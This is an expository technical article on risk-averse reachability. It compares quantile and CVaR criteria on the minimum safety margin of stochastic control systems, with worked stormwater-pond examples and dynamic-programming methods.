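# Risk-averse reachability: CVaR and quantile critics of the minimum safety margin

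## The minimum safety margin as a random quantity

Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, studies which states a system can reach. *Probabilistic reachability and safety for controlled discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) describes the general problem as determining whether a system's state will reach a certain set within some time horizon, from given starting states and possibly under control. In safety problems, the set contains states to avoid, such as a collision or a flood. Risk-averse reachability concerns systems with random disturbances, and judges a starting state or control policy by the worst part of its outcome distribution. Its two main measures, the quantile and the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), come from finance.

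### The system and its margin

Time runs in discrete steps. At step k the system is in a state x_k, a controller picks an action u_k, chance supplies a disturbance w_k, and the next state is

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

A policy is a rule for choosing each action based on what has happened so far. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019) use a stormwater pond as their example in *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems*. The state is the water level, the disturbance comes from the weather, and the pond overflows once the level passes 5 feet. They assume that the disturbances at different steps are independent and have known probabilities.

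The safety margin l(x) assigns each state x a number, which is zero or positive if the state is allowed and negative if it is a failure. For the pond, l(x) = 5 − x, the distance from the water up to the rim. Several requirements can be combined into one margin by taking the smallest of their individual margins. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car on a race track, where the margin is the smallest of the distance to the track's edge and the room left before the car exceeds its limits on speed and turning rate.

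The minimum margin M is the smallest value of l(x_k) along a trajectory. Suppose that during one storm the pond stands at 3, 4.2, 5.6 and 4.8 feet. The margins are 2, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.2, so M = −0.6. The trajectory fails exactly when M is below zero, and the distance below zero measures how badly it failed. A different storm can produce a different M, so for a given starting level and policy, M is a random variable. The rest of the subject is about how to use its distribution.

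One could sum the violations over time instead of taking the worst one, and most stochastic control theory uses sums. Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, argue for using the maximum when the size of a brief violation matters more than its accumulation over time. In stormwater systems, for example, the highest water level is a useful proxy for how far a flood spreads. In a pond that drains by gravity through an open outlet, it also determines the maximum discharge rate, which the downstream pipes must carry.

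Much of this literature uses costs instead of margins. A positive cost means failure, and the quantity of interest is the largest cost along the trajectory, which equals −M. Papers also differ on whether the boundary itself counts as failure. Chapman and colleagues count a pond at exactly 5 feet as a failure, whereas here a margin of zero is allowed.

### Worst case and probability

The oldest way to judge safety is to assume the worst disturbance from a known set. This gives a game in which the controller maximizes M and the disturbance minimizes it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time form of this game and is named after the partial differential equation that the game's value solves. If the value at a state is zero or more, some policy keeps the system safe from that state under any disturbance in the set. The states with this property form the largest set from which safety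 can be guaranteed in this way.

Worst-case analysis ignores how likely each disturbance is. If the disturbance set includes a storm that comes once in ten thousand years, that storm counts as much as ordinary rain. Chapman and colleagues point out that most storms do not cause major floods, and that a method which assumes harm will always occur may yield solutions of little practical use when the disturbance set is large. Some kinds of noise, such as Gaussian noise, have no largest value, so an engineer has to truncate the distribution to define a worst case.

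Stochastic reachability uses probabilities. Abate and colleagues characterise the set of starting states from which the system will stay inside the safe region with a given probability, and find "maximally safe" policies, which maximise this probability. The criterion is an expectation of indicator functions, each equal to 1 if the state at one moment is inside the region and 0 otherwise.

The indicators discard the size of the margin. An overflow of an inch and an overflow of three feet both count as one failure, and a trajectory that stays just below the rim counts as fully safe. Chapman and colleagues note that this is a problem when the boundary of the safe region is not known exactly, or when mild violations are inevitable but extreme ones must not happen. A town with old sewers, for example, will have some overflows under any policy, and a policy that slightly lowers their number by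 making the rare ones enormous would look like an improvement by these indicators.

### Recursion, discounting and the learned mean

Methods of both kinds rest on dynamic programming, which solves a problem over many steps by solving many problems of one step. It works for the minimum margin because the smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest margin from the next step on, whichever is less. Without disturbances this gives the safety Bellman equation,

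V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

in which V(x) is the best minimum margin attainable from x. Over a finite horizon one starts at the last step, where V = l, and works backwards over a grid of states. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit of the approach at about six.

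Reinforcement learning avoids the grid and needs no formula for f. An algorithm collects transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed, and trains a neural network, the critic, until its prediction at one step agrees with its prediction at the next. The safety Bellman equation is a poor thing to train on as it stands. Consider a pond whose level never changes. The equation becomes V = min{l, V}, and every number not above l solves it. Wang and colleagues therefore present the discounted safety Bellman equation,

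V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

with a discount factor γ below 1. For the still pond its only solution is V = l. More generally, each application of the right-hand side shrinks the largest gap between any two candidate functions by at least the factor γ. Mathematicians call this a contraction, and it means that repeated updates settle on a single answer. One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. For their race car Wang and colleagues set it to 0.9995, which on that reading makes an episode last about 2,000 steps on average. As γ approaches 1 the solution approaches the undiscounted value. Short of that limit the discount changes the quantity itself, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) faults some discounted formulations for gaining contraction at the price of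 the original meaning.

When disturbances are included again, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, and an ordinary critic averages over them. This is the third way of judging safety, by an expected margin, and it often results from applying a standard algorithm to a noisy system without much thought. Ganai and colleagues describe the learned value as the expected maximum cost along a trajectory, which in terms of margins is the mean of M with its sign changed. This description is only approximate, because the discounted equation for random dynamics, as Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) write it in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, has the expectation inside the minimum, which is generally not equal to the expectation of the minimum.

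Suppose the pond is 1 foot below its rim, and at the next and last step it will be either 1 foot over the rim or 3 feet below it, with equal chances. M is then −1 or 1, and its mean is 0. Without discounting, the recursion with the expectation inside computes min{1, (−1 + 3)/2} = 1, which is a foot of clearance even though the pond overflows half the time. If the training instead averages the sampled values of min{l(x), V(x′)}, where x′ is the next state, it gives the correct value, 0. Over longer horizons, however, V(x′) is itself an average inside a minimum, so this method too can overestimate the mean of M but never underestimate it.

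The exact mean would not be a much better test of safety, because good outcomes can offset bad ones. In the example the mean is zero, so the state passes the usual test V ≥ 0 even though its failure probability is one half. Ganai and colleagues make the related complaint that, under randomness, such a value is not useful for constraints the system must never break, because from most states some violation has a non-zero probability. As a remedy, they describe replacing the cost with an indicator of violation. The recursion then becomes exact, because a state already in violation has value 1 and any other state has the average value of its successors. But it computes only the probability of failure, so the depth of the failure is lost again.

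### The quantile and the CVaR of the margin

A criterion that keeps both the likelihood and the severity has to look at the lower tail of M. The tail level α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of worst outcomes to consider, so a smaller α is more cautious. The margin quantile, which finance calls value-at-risk, is

VaR_α(M) = the largest number m such that P(M < m) ≤ α.

The margin CVaR, CVaR_α(M), is the average of M over its worst fraction α of outcomes. For both measures, higher is safer. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula for the second that does not need the first. They wrote it for financial losses; for margins it becomes

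CVaR_α(M) = max over s of { s − E[max(s − M, 0)] / α }.

Here s is a trial threshold, and the expectation measures the average shortfall below it. Raising s slightly increases the first term by the same amount, while the second term reduces the expression by P(M < s)/α times that amount. The two effects balance where P(M < s) reaches α, so the maximization also yields the quantile. The expression is concave in s, so any local maximum is global. Once s is fixed, the only thing left to compute is an ordinary expectation, and much of the later work on planning depends on that.

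Suppose a policy for the pond leads to five possible values of M.

| Minimum margin M (feet) | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The pond overflows with probability 0.15, and the mean of M is 0.825. For α = 0.10, the quantile is −0.5, because M falls below −0.5 with probability 0.05, which is within the limit, but falls below any m slightly above −0.5 with probability 0.15, which exceeds it. With s = −0.5, the only outcome below s is −2, which has probability 0.05 and falls short by 1.5 feet, so the formula gives −0.5 − (0.05 × 1.5)/0.10 = −1.25. Averaging the worst tenth of outcomes directly gives the same value. That tenth consists of the whole 0.05 at −2 and half of the 0.10 at −0.5, so its average is (0.05 × −2 + 0.05 × −0.5)/0.10 = −1.25.

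Splitting the outcome at −0.5 in two changes the CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a distribution without jumps, for which CVaR is the average of the outcomes at or beyond the quantile. Here that average would include 15 per cent of the outcomes instead of 10, and would be −1. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that the optimisation formula remains correct when there are jumps, but the conditional average may not. Their "expected shortfall" is minus the margin CVaR.

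Other tail levels give the following values for the same pond.

| Tail level α | Quantile of M | CVaR of M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.825 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | −0.625 |
| 0.10 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 0.01 | −2 | −2 |

At α = 1, CVaR averages over all outcomes and so equals the mean. It falls as α shrinks, and near zero it equals the worst outcome that has positive probability. Chapman and colleagues use this range to move their analysis from the risk-neutral criterion to the worst case with a single parameter. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR changes continuously with α for every distribution, but the quantile can jump. Here it jumps from −2 to −0.5 at α = 0.05. Its value at the jump is a matter of convention, because every number from −2 to −0.5 qualifies as a 5 per cent quantile. The definition above picks the upper end.

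The row for α = 0.20 shows why many authors prefer CVaR. The quantile is half a foot above the danger line, but it doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes below it are. If the worst flood were 6 feet over the rim instead of 2, the quantile at α = 0.10 would stay at −0.5, while the CVaR would drop from −1.25 to −3.25. Chapman and colleagues criticise the quantile for this insensitivity and for a second defect, better known in finance: the quantile of a sum can be worse than the sum of the quantiles of its parts. For example, suppose two bonds each default with probability 4 per cent, but never together. At α = 0.05, each bond alone shows no loss, yet the pair shows the loss of a whole bond. This second defect matters less than the first for a single pond. The quantile is still useful because its sign indicates how the probability of overflow compares with α. A non-negative CVaR at level α also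 implies that this probability is at most α.

Papers differ in their conventions for levels as well as signs. Rockafellar and Uryasev label a tail by its confidence β = 1 − α, so their usual values of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to tail levels α of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. Chapman and colleagues call α itself the "confidence level".

### Learning a distribution

An ordinary critic learns only a mean, which determines neither the quantile nor the CVaR. Distributional reinforcement learning trains the critic to describe the whole distribution, often as a list of quantiles. To learn the quantile at level α, training penalises the prediction s by α for each unit the outcome lies above it and by 1 − α for each unit the outcome lies below it. At α = 0.10, the penalty for a prediction that is too high is nine times the penalty for one that is too low by the same amount, which pushes s down into the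 tail. Acerbi and Tasche record that the expected penalty is smallest exactly at the quantile, and their algebra shows that minimising it over s is equivalent to maximising Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression. They also prove that CVaR at level α is the average of all the quantiles below level α, so a critic that outputs enough quantiles can approximate CVaR without further training by averaging those below level α.

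Robotics researchers already train such critics for safety. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses one with evenly spaced quantiles to estimate the CVaR of a robot's cumulative cost. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control …*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) add a CVaR term to a similar method and prove that its update is a contraction in Wasserstein distance. In their simulations, a mobile robot that had to avoid a moving hazard reached its goal more often and collided less than under risk-neutral training. Both methods learn the distribution of a sum of costs, to which each step adds. The minimum margin instead satisfies M = min{l(x), M′}, where M′ is the minimum margin from the next step on, and most steps leave it unchanged.

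## What a tail condition on the margin guarantees

Suppose we know the exact distribution of M for a given starting state and policy, with no error from a learned critic or a limited number of rollouts. If either the margin quantile or the margin CVaR is at least zero, the probability of failure is at most α. The CVaR condition also limits deep failures more tightly than shallow ones, but some policies with a failure probability of at most α do not meet it.

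### The failure probability

For any tail level α between 0 and 1,

VaR_α(M) ≥ 0 exactly when P(M < 0) ≤ α.

The proof needs only the definition of the quantile q as the largest m for which P(M < m) ≤ α. If P(M < 0) ≤ α, then m = 0 satisfies this condition, so q ≥ 0. Conversely, if q ≥ 0, every trajectory with M below 0 also has M below q, so P(M < 0) ≤ P(M < q) ≤ α. Operations researchers call P(M < 0) ≤ α a chance constraint, meaning a limit on the probability of violating a requirement. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) treats it as another way to write the quantile condition q ≥ 0.

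For CVaR the implication runs in one direction only:

CVaR_α(M) ≥ 0 implies P(M < 0) ≤ α.

CVaR averages the quantiles at all levels below α, and none of these exceeds the quantile at α, VaR_α(M). So if CVaR is non-negative, VaR_α(M) is too.

A longer proof also says something about severity. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, a non-negative CVaR means that some threshold s satisfies E[max(s − M, 0)] ≤ αs. The left side cannot be negative, so neither can s. If s = 0, the average depth of failure is zero, and failure has probability zero. If s is positive, consider the trajectories that fail by d or more. Each of them falls short of s by at least s + d, so (s + d) · P(M ≤ −d) ≤ αs, which gives

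P(M ≤ −d) ≤ α · s / (s + d).

As d shrinks to zero, the right side approaches α, which gives the failure guarantee again. For larger d the bound is tighter. The quantile can serve as s, so if a pond meets the CVaR condition and its quantile is 1 foot, overflows of 3 feet or more have probability at most α/4. The quantile condition gives no such bound. This argument is a form of Markov's inequality, and Stanford's *Chance constrained optimization* lecture slides derive the CVaR condition from it.

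The converse is false. The pond in the earlier table overflows with probability 0.15, which is within the limit for α = 0.20, but its CVaR at that level is −0.625.

### Trajectories that touch the boundary

Chapman and colleagues count the boundary itself as failure, so the lemma in their 2019 paper on the pond is slightly stronger. In terms of margins, it is that CVaR_α(M) ≥ 0 implies P(M ≤ 0) ≤ α. If the water peaks at exactly 5 feet in every storm, then M is always zero and so is its CVaR, but P(M ≤ 0) = 1, so the lemma is false for this pond at every α below 1.

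The error affects only the case s = 0. When s is positive, the inequality above also holds with d = 0, which gives P(M ≤ 0) ≤ α, as the lemma claims. When s = 0, M is never negative, so the lemma fails only for systems that never cross the boundary but touch it with probability greater than α. Such systems are plausible because the runoff in the 2019 model takes only ten values, so M takes finitely many values and one of them could be zero. An easy repair is to require the CVaR to be strictly positive, or to count a margin of zero as allowed, as Nemirovski and Shapiro do.

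### The risk-sensitive safe set

So far the policy has been fixed. A designer often wants to know from which states any policy at all would be good enough. Chapman and colleagues answer this with the risk-sensitive safe set. For a tail level α and a required level ρ, it is

S(α, ρ) = { x : max over policies of CVaR_α(M) ≥ ρ },

where M belongs to trajectories that start at x. (They use costs, and their level r equals −ρ.) In the 2019 model, the controls and disturbances take finitely many values, so a best policy exists. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, allow continuous states and controls, where policies may come arbitrarily close to the best value without attaining it. They also define a version of the set for one given policy, which lets an engineer check the safety of a controller designed for another purpose,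 such as saving fuel.

The required level ρ is in the same units as the margin. For the pond, ρ = −0.25 allows an average overflow of up to 0.25 feet (3 inches) in the worst fraction α of storms. Chapman and colleagues simulated four hours of a design storm, a synthetic storm based on historical rainfall. For most values of α, even a pond that started empty overflowed by an average of at least 0.25 feet in the worst fraction α of outcomes. The water in this model could only rise, so no controller could do better than keeping the valve open throughout. Chapman and colleagues concluded that the pond was probably too small.

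Lowering α or raising ρ can only remove states from S(α, ρ), so the sets are nested. Lowering α cannot raise any policy's CVaR, so it cannot raise the best value over all policies. Raising ρ leaves that value unchanged but raises the threshold it must meet. By the guarantee above, each state in S(α, 0) has a policy that fails from there with probability at most α. If no policy attains the best value, the guarantee requires that value to be strictly above zero.

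The probabilistic safe set of Abate, Prandini and colleagues, with a required safety probability of 1 − ε, is the special case in which every allowed state has margin 0 and every failed state has margin −1. M is then −1 if the trajectory fails and 0 otherwise. At α = 1 the CVaR of M is its mean, which equals minus the failure probability, so setting ρ = −ε requires the failure probability to be at most ε. The 2019 pond paper needs a shift of one half in both the cost and the level, because its costs must be strictly negative inside the safe region. A follow-up paper, *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019), drops the shift. The match is exact except for the kind of system and policy. Abate and colleagues study hybrid systems, whose state combines a discrete mode with continuous quantities, such as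 which room a heater is warming and the temperature of each room. Their policies depend only on the current state and time, whereas those in the pond paper may use the whole history.

With these two-valued margins, a smaller α adds nothing. If the failure probability is p, the CVaR is −p/α until it reaches −1, so a condition on the CVaR is just a condition on p. CVaR adds information only when the margins have different sizes.

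### Two policies that fail equally often

Take α = 0.05 and two policies, each of which fails with probability 0.02.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin with probability 0.98 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Margin with probability 0.02 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Mean | 0.978 | 0.136 |
| Quantile at α = 0.05 | 1 | 0.2 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 0.56 | −1.08 |

The worst 5 per cent of outcomes consists of the 2 per cent that are failures and 3 per cent that have the good outcome. The average margin over these outcomes is (0.02 × −0.1 + 0.03 × 1)/0.05 = 0.56 for A and (0.02 × −3 + 0.03 × 0.2)/0.05 = −1.08 for B. Both policies pass the quantile test and would pass a test on the mean, but only A passes the CVaR test.

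The quantile test accepts both policies at any tail level α of 0.02 or more. The CVaR test accepts A at α of 0.022 or more, but B only at 0.32 or more. A's failures are shallow enough that a little slack from good outcomes offsets them, while B's failures need much more.

A still fails 2 per cent of the time. Over fifty independent storms, it would overflow at least once with probability 0.64. The CVaR of 0.56 averages these failures with near-normal outcomes, so it can be positive even though some outcomes are failures.

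### The scale of the margin

CVaR lets good outcomes inside the tail offset bad ones, so its sign depends on how much the margin increases with a safe state's distance from the boundary. Many papers clip the margin, replacing every positive value with zero. A's worst 5 per cent then averages (0.02 × −0.1)/0.05 = −0.04, so A fails the condition CVaR ≥ 0. With clipped margins, a policy meets this condition only if it is safe with probability one, whatever the value of α, because the tail contains no positive values to offset a failure.

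Increasing the positive margins has the opposite effect. If the designer multiplies them all by ten, B's good outcome rises from 0.2 to 2, its CVaR rises to exactly zero, and B passes, even though the system and its failures have not changed.

Rescaling the margin does not change the sign of its quantile as long as negative margins stay negative and the others stay non-negative, because that sign depends only on P(M < 0). Multiplying every margin by the same positive constant, as in a change from feet to metres, does not change the sign of CVaR either. But when one margin combines several requirements, such as a car's distance from the track's edge and how far its speed is below a limit, the relative scaling of metres and metres per second can determine whether the car passes the CVaR test.

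Chapman and colleagues (2021) use the scale of the margin to express preferences. In their example of a thermostat that should hold a room between 20 and 21 °C, the margin grows towards the middle of the range because they prefer temperatures near 20.5 °C. In their stormwater example, they clip the margin so that a town can use the full capacity of its tanks without penalty. If the margin is clipped, the designer has to set the required level ρ below zero, or only policies that never fail will pass.

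*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses a less arbitrary scale. It measures a trajectory by its distance from the nearest trajectory that violates the requirement, where the distance between two trajectories is their largest separation at any moment. If the requirement is to stay out of a failure region, this distance is how close the trajectory comes to that region. Any disturbance that shifts the trajectory by less than this distance leaves it safe. If the quantile of this distance at level α is half a metre, then with probability at least 1 − α the trajectory would stay safe under any shift smaller than half a metre.

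Their distance is zero for every trajectory that fails, which is the reverse of clipping the positive side. On this scale A has a CVaR of 0.6 and B has 0.12, and neither value depends on the fact that B's failures are thirty times as deep as A's. The scale is suitable for measuring how close a system comes to failing, but it can't rank failures by depth.

### Reweighted probabilities

CVaR_α(M) is also the lowest mean of M that an adversary can reach by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, provided that no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/α and the probabilities still sum to one. Chapman and colleagues (2021) state this for general distributions, where the cap applies to the density of the new distribution relative to the old.

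At α = 0.05, the adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 20. For policy B, it raises the probability of the −3 outcome from 0.02 to 0.4, leaving 0.6 for the good outcome. The mean is then 0.4 × −3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = −1.08, the same value as before. Chapman and colleagues accordingly describe CVaR as a "robustified" expectation in the follow-up paper.

This gives some protection against a wrong model. If policy A's true distribution lies within the cap, its mean margin is at least 0.56. But the protection covers only the mean, and A still fails 40 per cent of the time under the adversary's distribution. An outcome with probability zero in the model also keeps probability zero under every reweighting, so a kind of storm the modeller never imagined has no effect on CVaR.

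The cap also applies to whole trajectories, and errors in the disturbance model compound from step to step. The pond model has 48 steps, so if the modelled probability of the disturbance is too low by a factor of 1.1 at every step, the probability of the whole trajectory is too low by a factor of 1.1⁴⁸, or about 97. The error at each step must be at most about 6 per cent to guarantee that the trajectory's probability is too low by no more than a factor of 20.

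### The whole trajectory or each moment

Some methods impose a tail condition at each time separately instead of on the minimum margin. Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, measure the distance from the state to the safe region, which is zero inside it. At every stage they require the CVaR of the coming distance, given the history so far, to be at most δ. Since this distance is a clipped margin, δ = 0 again demands safety with probability one, as they prove. For positive δ, they prove that the state stays within δ of the safe region at all T stages with probability at least (1 − α)^T. (Their own α is the confidence, 1 − α here.)

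This bound weakens quickly as T grows. For α = 0.05 and 48 stages it is only 0.085, and raising it to 0.95 would require an α of about 0.001 at each stage. The true probability is higher when low margins tend to occur together, but they may not. Suppose the margin at each of 48 steps is, independently, 1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01. Each step has a CVaR of 0.6 at α = 0.05 and passes comfortably, but the trajectory fails with probability 0.38, and the CVaR of M is −1.

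Conversely, M is never larger than the margin at any single time, so its CVaR is never larger either. If the whole trajectory passes, every moment therefore passes too, provided each moment is evaluated from the start. Samuelson and Yang instead require their condition to hold after every history. This rules out some policies that pass the whole-trajectory test, such as one where a rare run of bad weather leads to a state from which failure is certain. They chose this condition because CVaR evaluated only from the start doesn't break up into the one-step problems that dynamic programming needs.

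Chapman and colleagues (2021) prefer to judge the trajectory as a whole, which seems right for floods and collisions because one failure is enough to do the damage. The public will also read "5 per cent" as applying to the whole storm rather than to each five-minute interval.

The same issue arises when a specification has several parts. Lindemann and colleagues apply the quantile or CVaR to a whole specification, written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. A specification might require a robot to visit region A and then B while avoiding C and D. Some earlier work instead constrained the risk of each elementary condition separately. With limits of 5 per cent each for hitting C and hitting D, the robot could hit one or the other 10 per cent of the time.

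### Choosing between the quantile and CVaR

The quantile test is the better choice when the requirement is a limit on how often failures occur. It is exact, so it rejects no policy that meets the limit, and nobody has to decide how many feet of spare capacity offset one foot of flood. It also suits failures without meaningful degrees. For example, if a robot arm must not touch a person, the computed depth of overlap is a poor measure of harm.

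CVaR is the better choice when severity matters and the margin measures it. In their paper on maximum costs, Chapman and colleagues add that CVaR's parameter has a plain meaning, the fraction of worst cases. They find this lacking in the older exponential criterion, which penalises an exponential function of the cost. The follow-up paper compared the two criteria on a two-tank stormwater system and a thermostat. The exponential criterion could produce a policy with a lower mean and variance of cost, but not necessarily the lowest average cost among the worst outcomes.

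Computation is another reason to use CVaR. Nemirovski and Shapiro point out that a chance constraint can be hard even to check, and that the decisions it permits may form a non-convex set, which makes optimisation difficult. They therefore look for convex conditions that imply the chance constraint, using bounds of the form P(M < 0) ≤ E[ψ(−M/t)], where t > 0 is a scale and ψ is a non-negative, non-decreasing convex function with ψ(0) = 1 and ψ(z) > 1 for z > 0. The tightest bound in this family comes from ψ(z) = max(1 + z, 0), and optimising over t turns it into the CVaR condition. An exponential ψ gives a looser bound that is often easier to compute.

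This argument is weaker in control than in finance, because the CVaR condition is convex only if M is a concave function of the decisions. M is concave for linear dynamics with a convex safe region and actions fixed in advance, but generally not for a pond whose outflow depends on the square root of the water level.

The CVaR test is more conservative than the quantile test at the same α. If M has a normal distribution and α = 0.05, the quantile test requires the mean to be at least 1.64 standard deviations above zero, and the CVaR test requires 2.06, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 2 per cent. For normal margins, the CVaR test is therefore just a stricter quantile test. The two differ by more than strictness only when tails have different shapes, as those of A and B do. The Stanford slides include a numerical example with ten random constraints that must all hold with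 probability 0.90. The CVaR version satisfied them in 96 per cent of 10,000 fresh samples, so it failed in 4 per cent, less than half of the permitted 10 per cent.

Neither test justifies a very small α. According to the slides, a confidence of 0.999 is meaningless unless one is sure about the tails of the distribution. CVaR depends on more of the tail than the quantile does.

A designer can also use both. The quantile test at zero limits how often the system fails, and a CVaR condition with a negative required level on the clipped margin limits the average depth. With ρ = −0.5 and α = 0.05, A passes the CVaR condition at −0.04 and B fails it at −1.2. Neither result depends on the credit given to safe states.

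## Exact planning for the quantile and the CVaR

To apply either test, a designer needs the best quantile or CVaR that any policy can reach from a given state. Dynamic programming can compute both if the designer knows the dynamics and the disturbance probabilities and the state has only a few variables. Computing the quantile requires solving a series of ordinary stochastic reachability problems. Computing the CVaR also requires an extra state variable, the running minimum, which is the smallest margin so far.

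### The quantile, one threshold at a time

The minimum margin M is at least c exactly when the trajectory never leaves the set of states with l(x) ≥ c. For the pond and c = 0.5, this set contains the water levels up to 4.5 feet. Let p(x, c) be the highest probability of staying in the set that any policy can achieve from x. A policy has VaR_α(M) ≥ c exactly when P(M < c) ≤ α, so

best VaR_α(M) from x = the largest c for which p(x, c) ≥ 1 − α.

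Finding p for one value of c is the problem that Abate and colleagues solved, with the boundary of the safe region shifted. Let P_k(x) be the best probability of staying in the set from step k onwards. It is zero if l(x) < c. Otherwise P_N(x) = 1 at the last step, and at earlier steps

P_k(x) = max over u of E[P_{k+1}(f(x, u, w))].

The answer is p(x, c) = P_0(x). The recursion doesn't have to track past margins. Once the margin drops below c, the trajectory permanently counts as lost. Until then, the running minimum is at least c, and how far above c it is makes no difference.

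Suppose that from some starting level the best probabilities are 0.995 for c = −0.5, 0.97 for c = 0, 0.93 for c = 0.5 and 0.80 for c = 1. For α = 0.05 the required probability is 0.95, which c = 0 meets and c = 0.5 does not, so the best quantile lies between 0 and 0.5 feet. For α = 0.10 the required probability is 0.90, so the best quantile lies between 0.5 and 1 foot. The same four problems can be used for every α and every starting state. A designer interested in only one α and one starting state can instead halve the interval repeatedly, and eight problems narrow a range of 2 feet to less than 0.01 feet.

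Each threshold c has its own best policy. Below c, the recursion assigns zero to every action, so it does not distinguish between them once the water has passed the threshold. A controller following it could leave the valve shut during a flood without reducing the probability it maximizes. The designer has to add a rule for this situation, such as switching to a policy that limits the depth, and this rule does not affect the quantile.

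Sums of rewards are harder, because whether a total will reach c depends on how much the system has already collected. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes a recursion for this case that takes the quantile level as a second argument. To act on it, the controller must track the reward collected so far and use it to compute the quantile level for the current state. The threshold method for a minimum needs neither this recursion nor the tracking.

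### Why the CVaR depends on the past

In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for the CVaR, the policy affects only the expected shortfall E[max(s − M, 0)] below a threshold s. For a given s, the best policy therefore minimizes this shortfall. Unlike the event M ≥ c, the shortfall varies in size, so a trajectory whose margin has already fallen below s can still get worse.

Suppose s = 0, a pond's water is now 1 foot below the rim, and one step remains. The controller can choose an option that leads to a margin of −1 for certain, or one that leads to −3 with probability 0.2 and +1 otherwise. The expected shortfalls depend on what happened earlier.

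| Running minimum | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 |

If the pond has not yet overflowed, the gamble is better because it will probably avoid an overflow. If the water has already been 2 feet over the rim, the gamble's good outcome does not help, since M stays at −2. The sure overflow of 1 foot does no additional harm, while the gamble might deepen the worst flood to 3 feet. The water level is the same in both rows, so no rule based on the level alone can choose correctly in both.

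### The recursion on the running minimum

Chapman and colleagues solved this problem in their paper on maximum costs. They assume that the margin is continuous and bounded, that the set of actions is closed and bounded (a valve position between 0 and 1, for instance), and that the dynamics are continuous. The disturbance distribution may depend continuously on the current state and action, but given these, each disturbance must be independent of the others. Under these conditions, a best policy exists. The dynamics can be nonlinear, the noise non-Gaussian and the safe region nonconvex.

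The method begins by exchanging two optimisations. The best CVaR is a maximum over policies of a maximum over thresholds, and two maximisations can always trade places:

best CVaR_α(M) from x = max over s of { s − D_s(x)/α },

where D_s(x) is the smallest expected shortfall below s that any policy can achieve from x. With s fixed, the inner problem is to minimise an ordinary expectation, and dynamic programming applies once the state includes the running minimum z. In terms of margins, the recursion starts at the last step with

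J_N(x, z) = max( s − min{z, l(x)}, 0 )

and works backwards through

J_k(x, z) = min over u of E[ J_{k+1}( f(x, u, w), min{z, l(x)} ) ].

At the start there is no earlier margin, so z takes the highest possible value b, and D_s(x) = J_0(x, b). The last step is to search over s. Chapman and colleagues prove that a best s exists between the lowest and highest possible margins, so the search can be limited to that range.

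Adding a first stage before the gamble illustrates the whole method. With probability 0.1, a cloudburst takes the water 2 feet over the rim before it drains back, and with probability 0.9 the weather is calm. Either way, the pond then stands 1 foot below the rim and the controller faces the choice above. For s = 0, the best expected shortfall is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.74. Always gambling gives 0.76, and always taking the sure option gives 1.1. The following table gives the results for other thresholds, with s − D_s/α in the last four columns.

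| s | D_s | α = 0.1 | α = 0.45 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | 0.1 | −2 | −1.22 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 0.74 | −7.4 | −1.64 | −1.48 | −0.74 |
| 1 | 1.02 | −9.2 | −1.27 | −1.04 | −0.02 |

The best CVaR at each tail level is the largest number in its column: −2, −1.22, −1.04 and −0.02. The column for D_s does not depend on α, so one family of solutions serves every tail level. The computationally heavy recursions run once for each s, and each additional α then requires only one more pass over a short list. Changing the required level ρ of a safe set does not require rerunning the recursions either, because ρ enters only in the final comparison.

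In the column for α = 0.5, the values rise to −1.2, fall to −1.48 and rise again to −1.04. The expression is concave in s for a fixed policy, but here the best policy is chosen separately for each s, and the maximum of several concave functions is generally not concave. A search that climbs from a low threshold could therefore stop at the lower peak, so the planner should scan the whole range.

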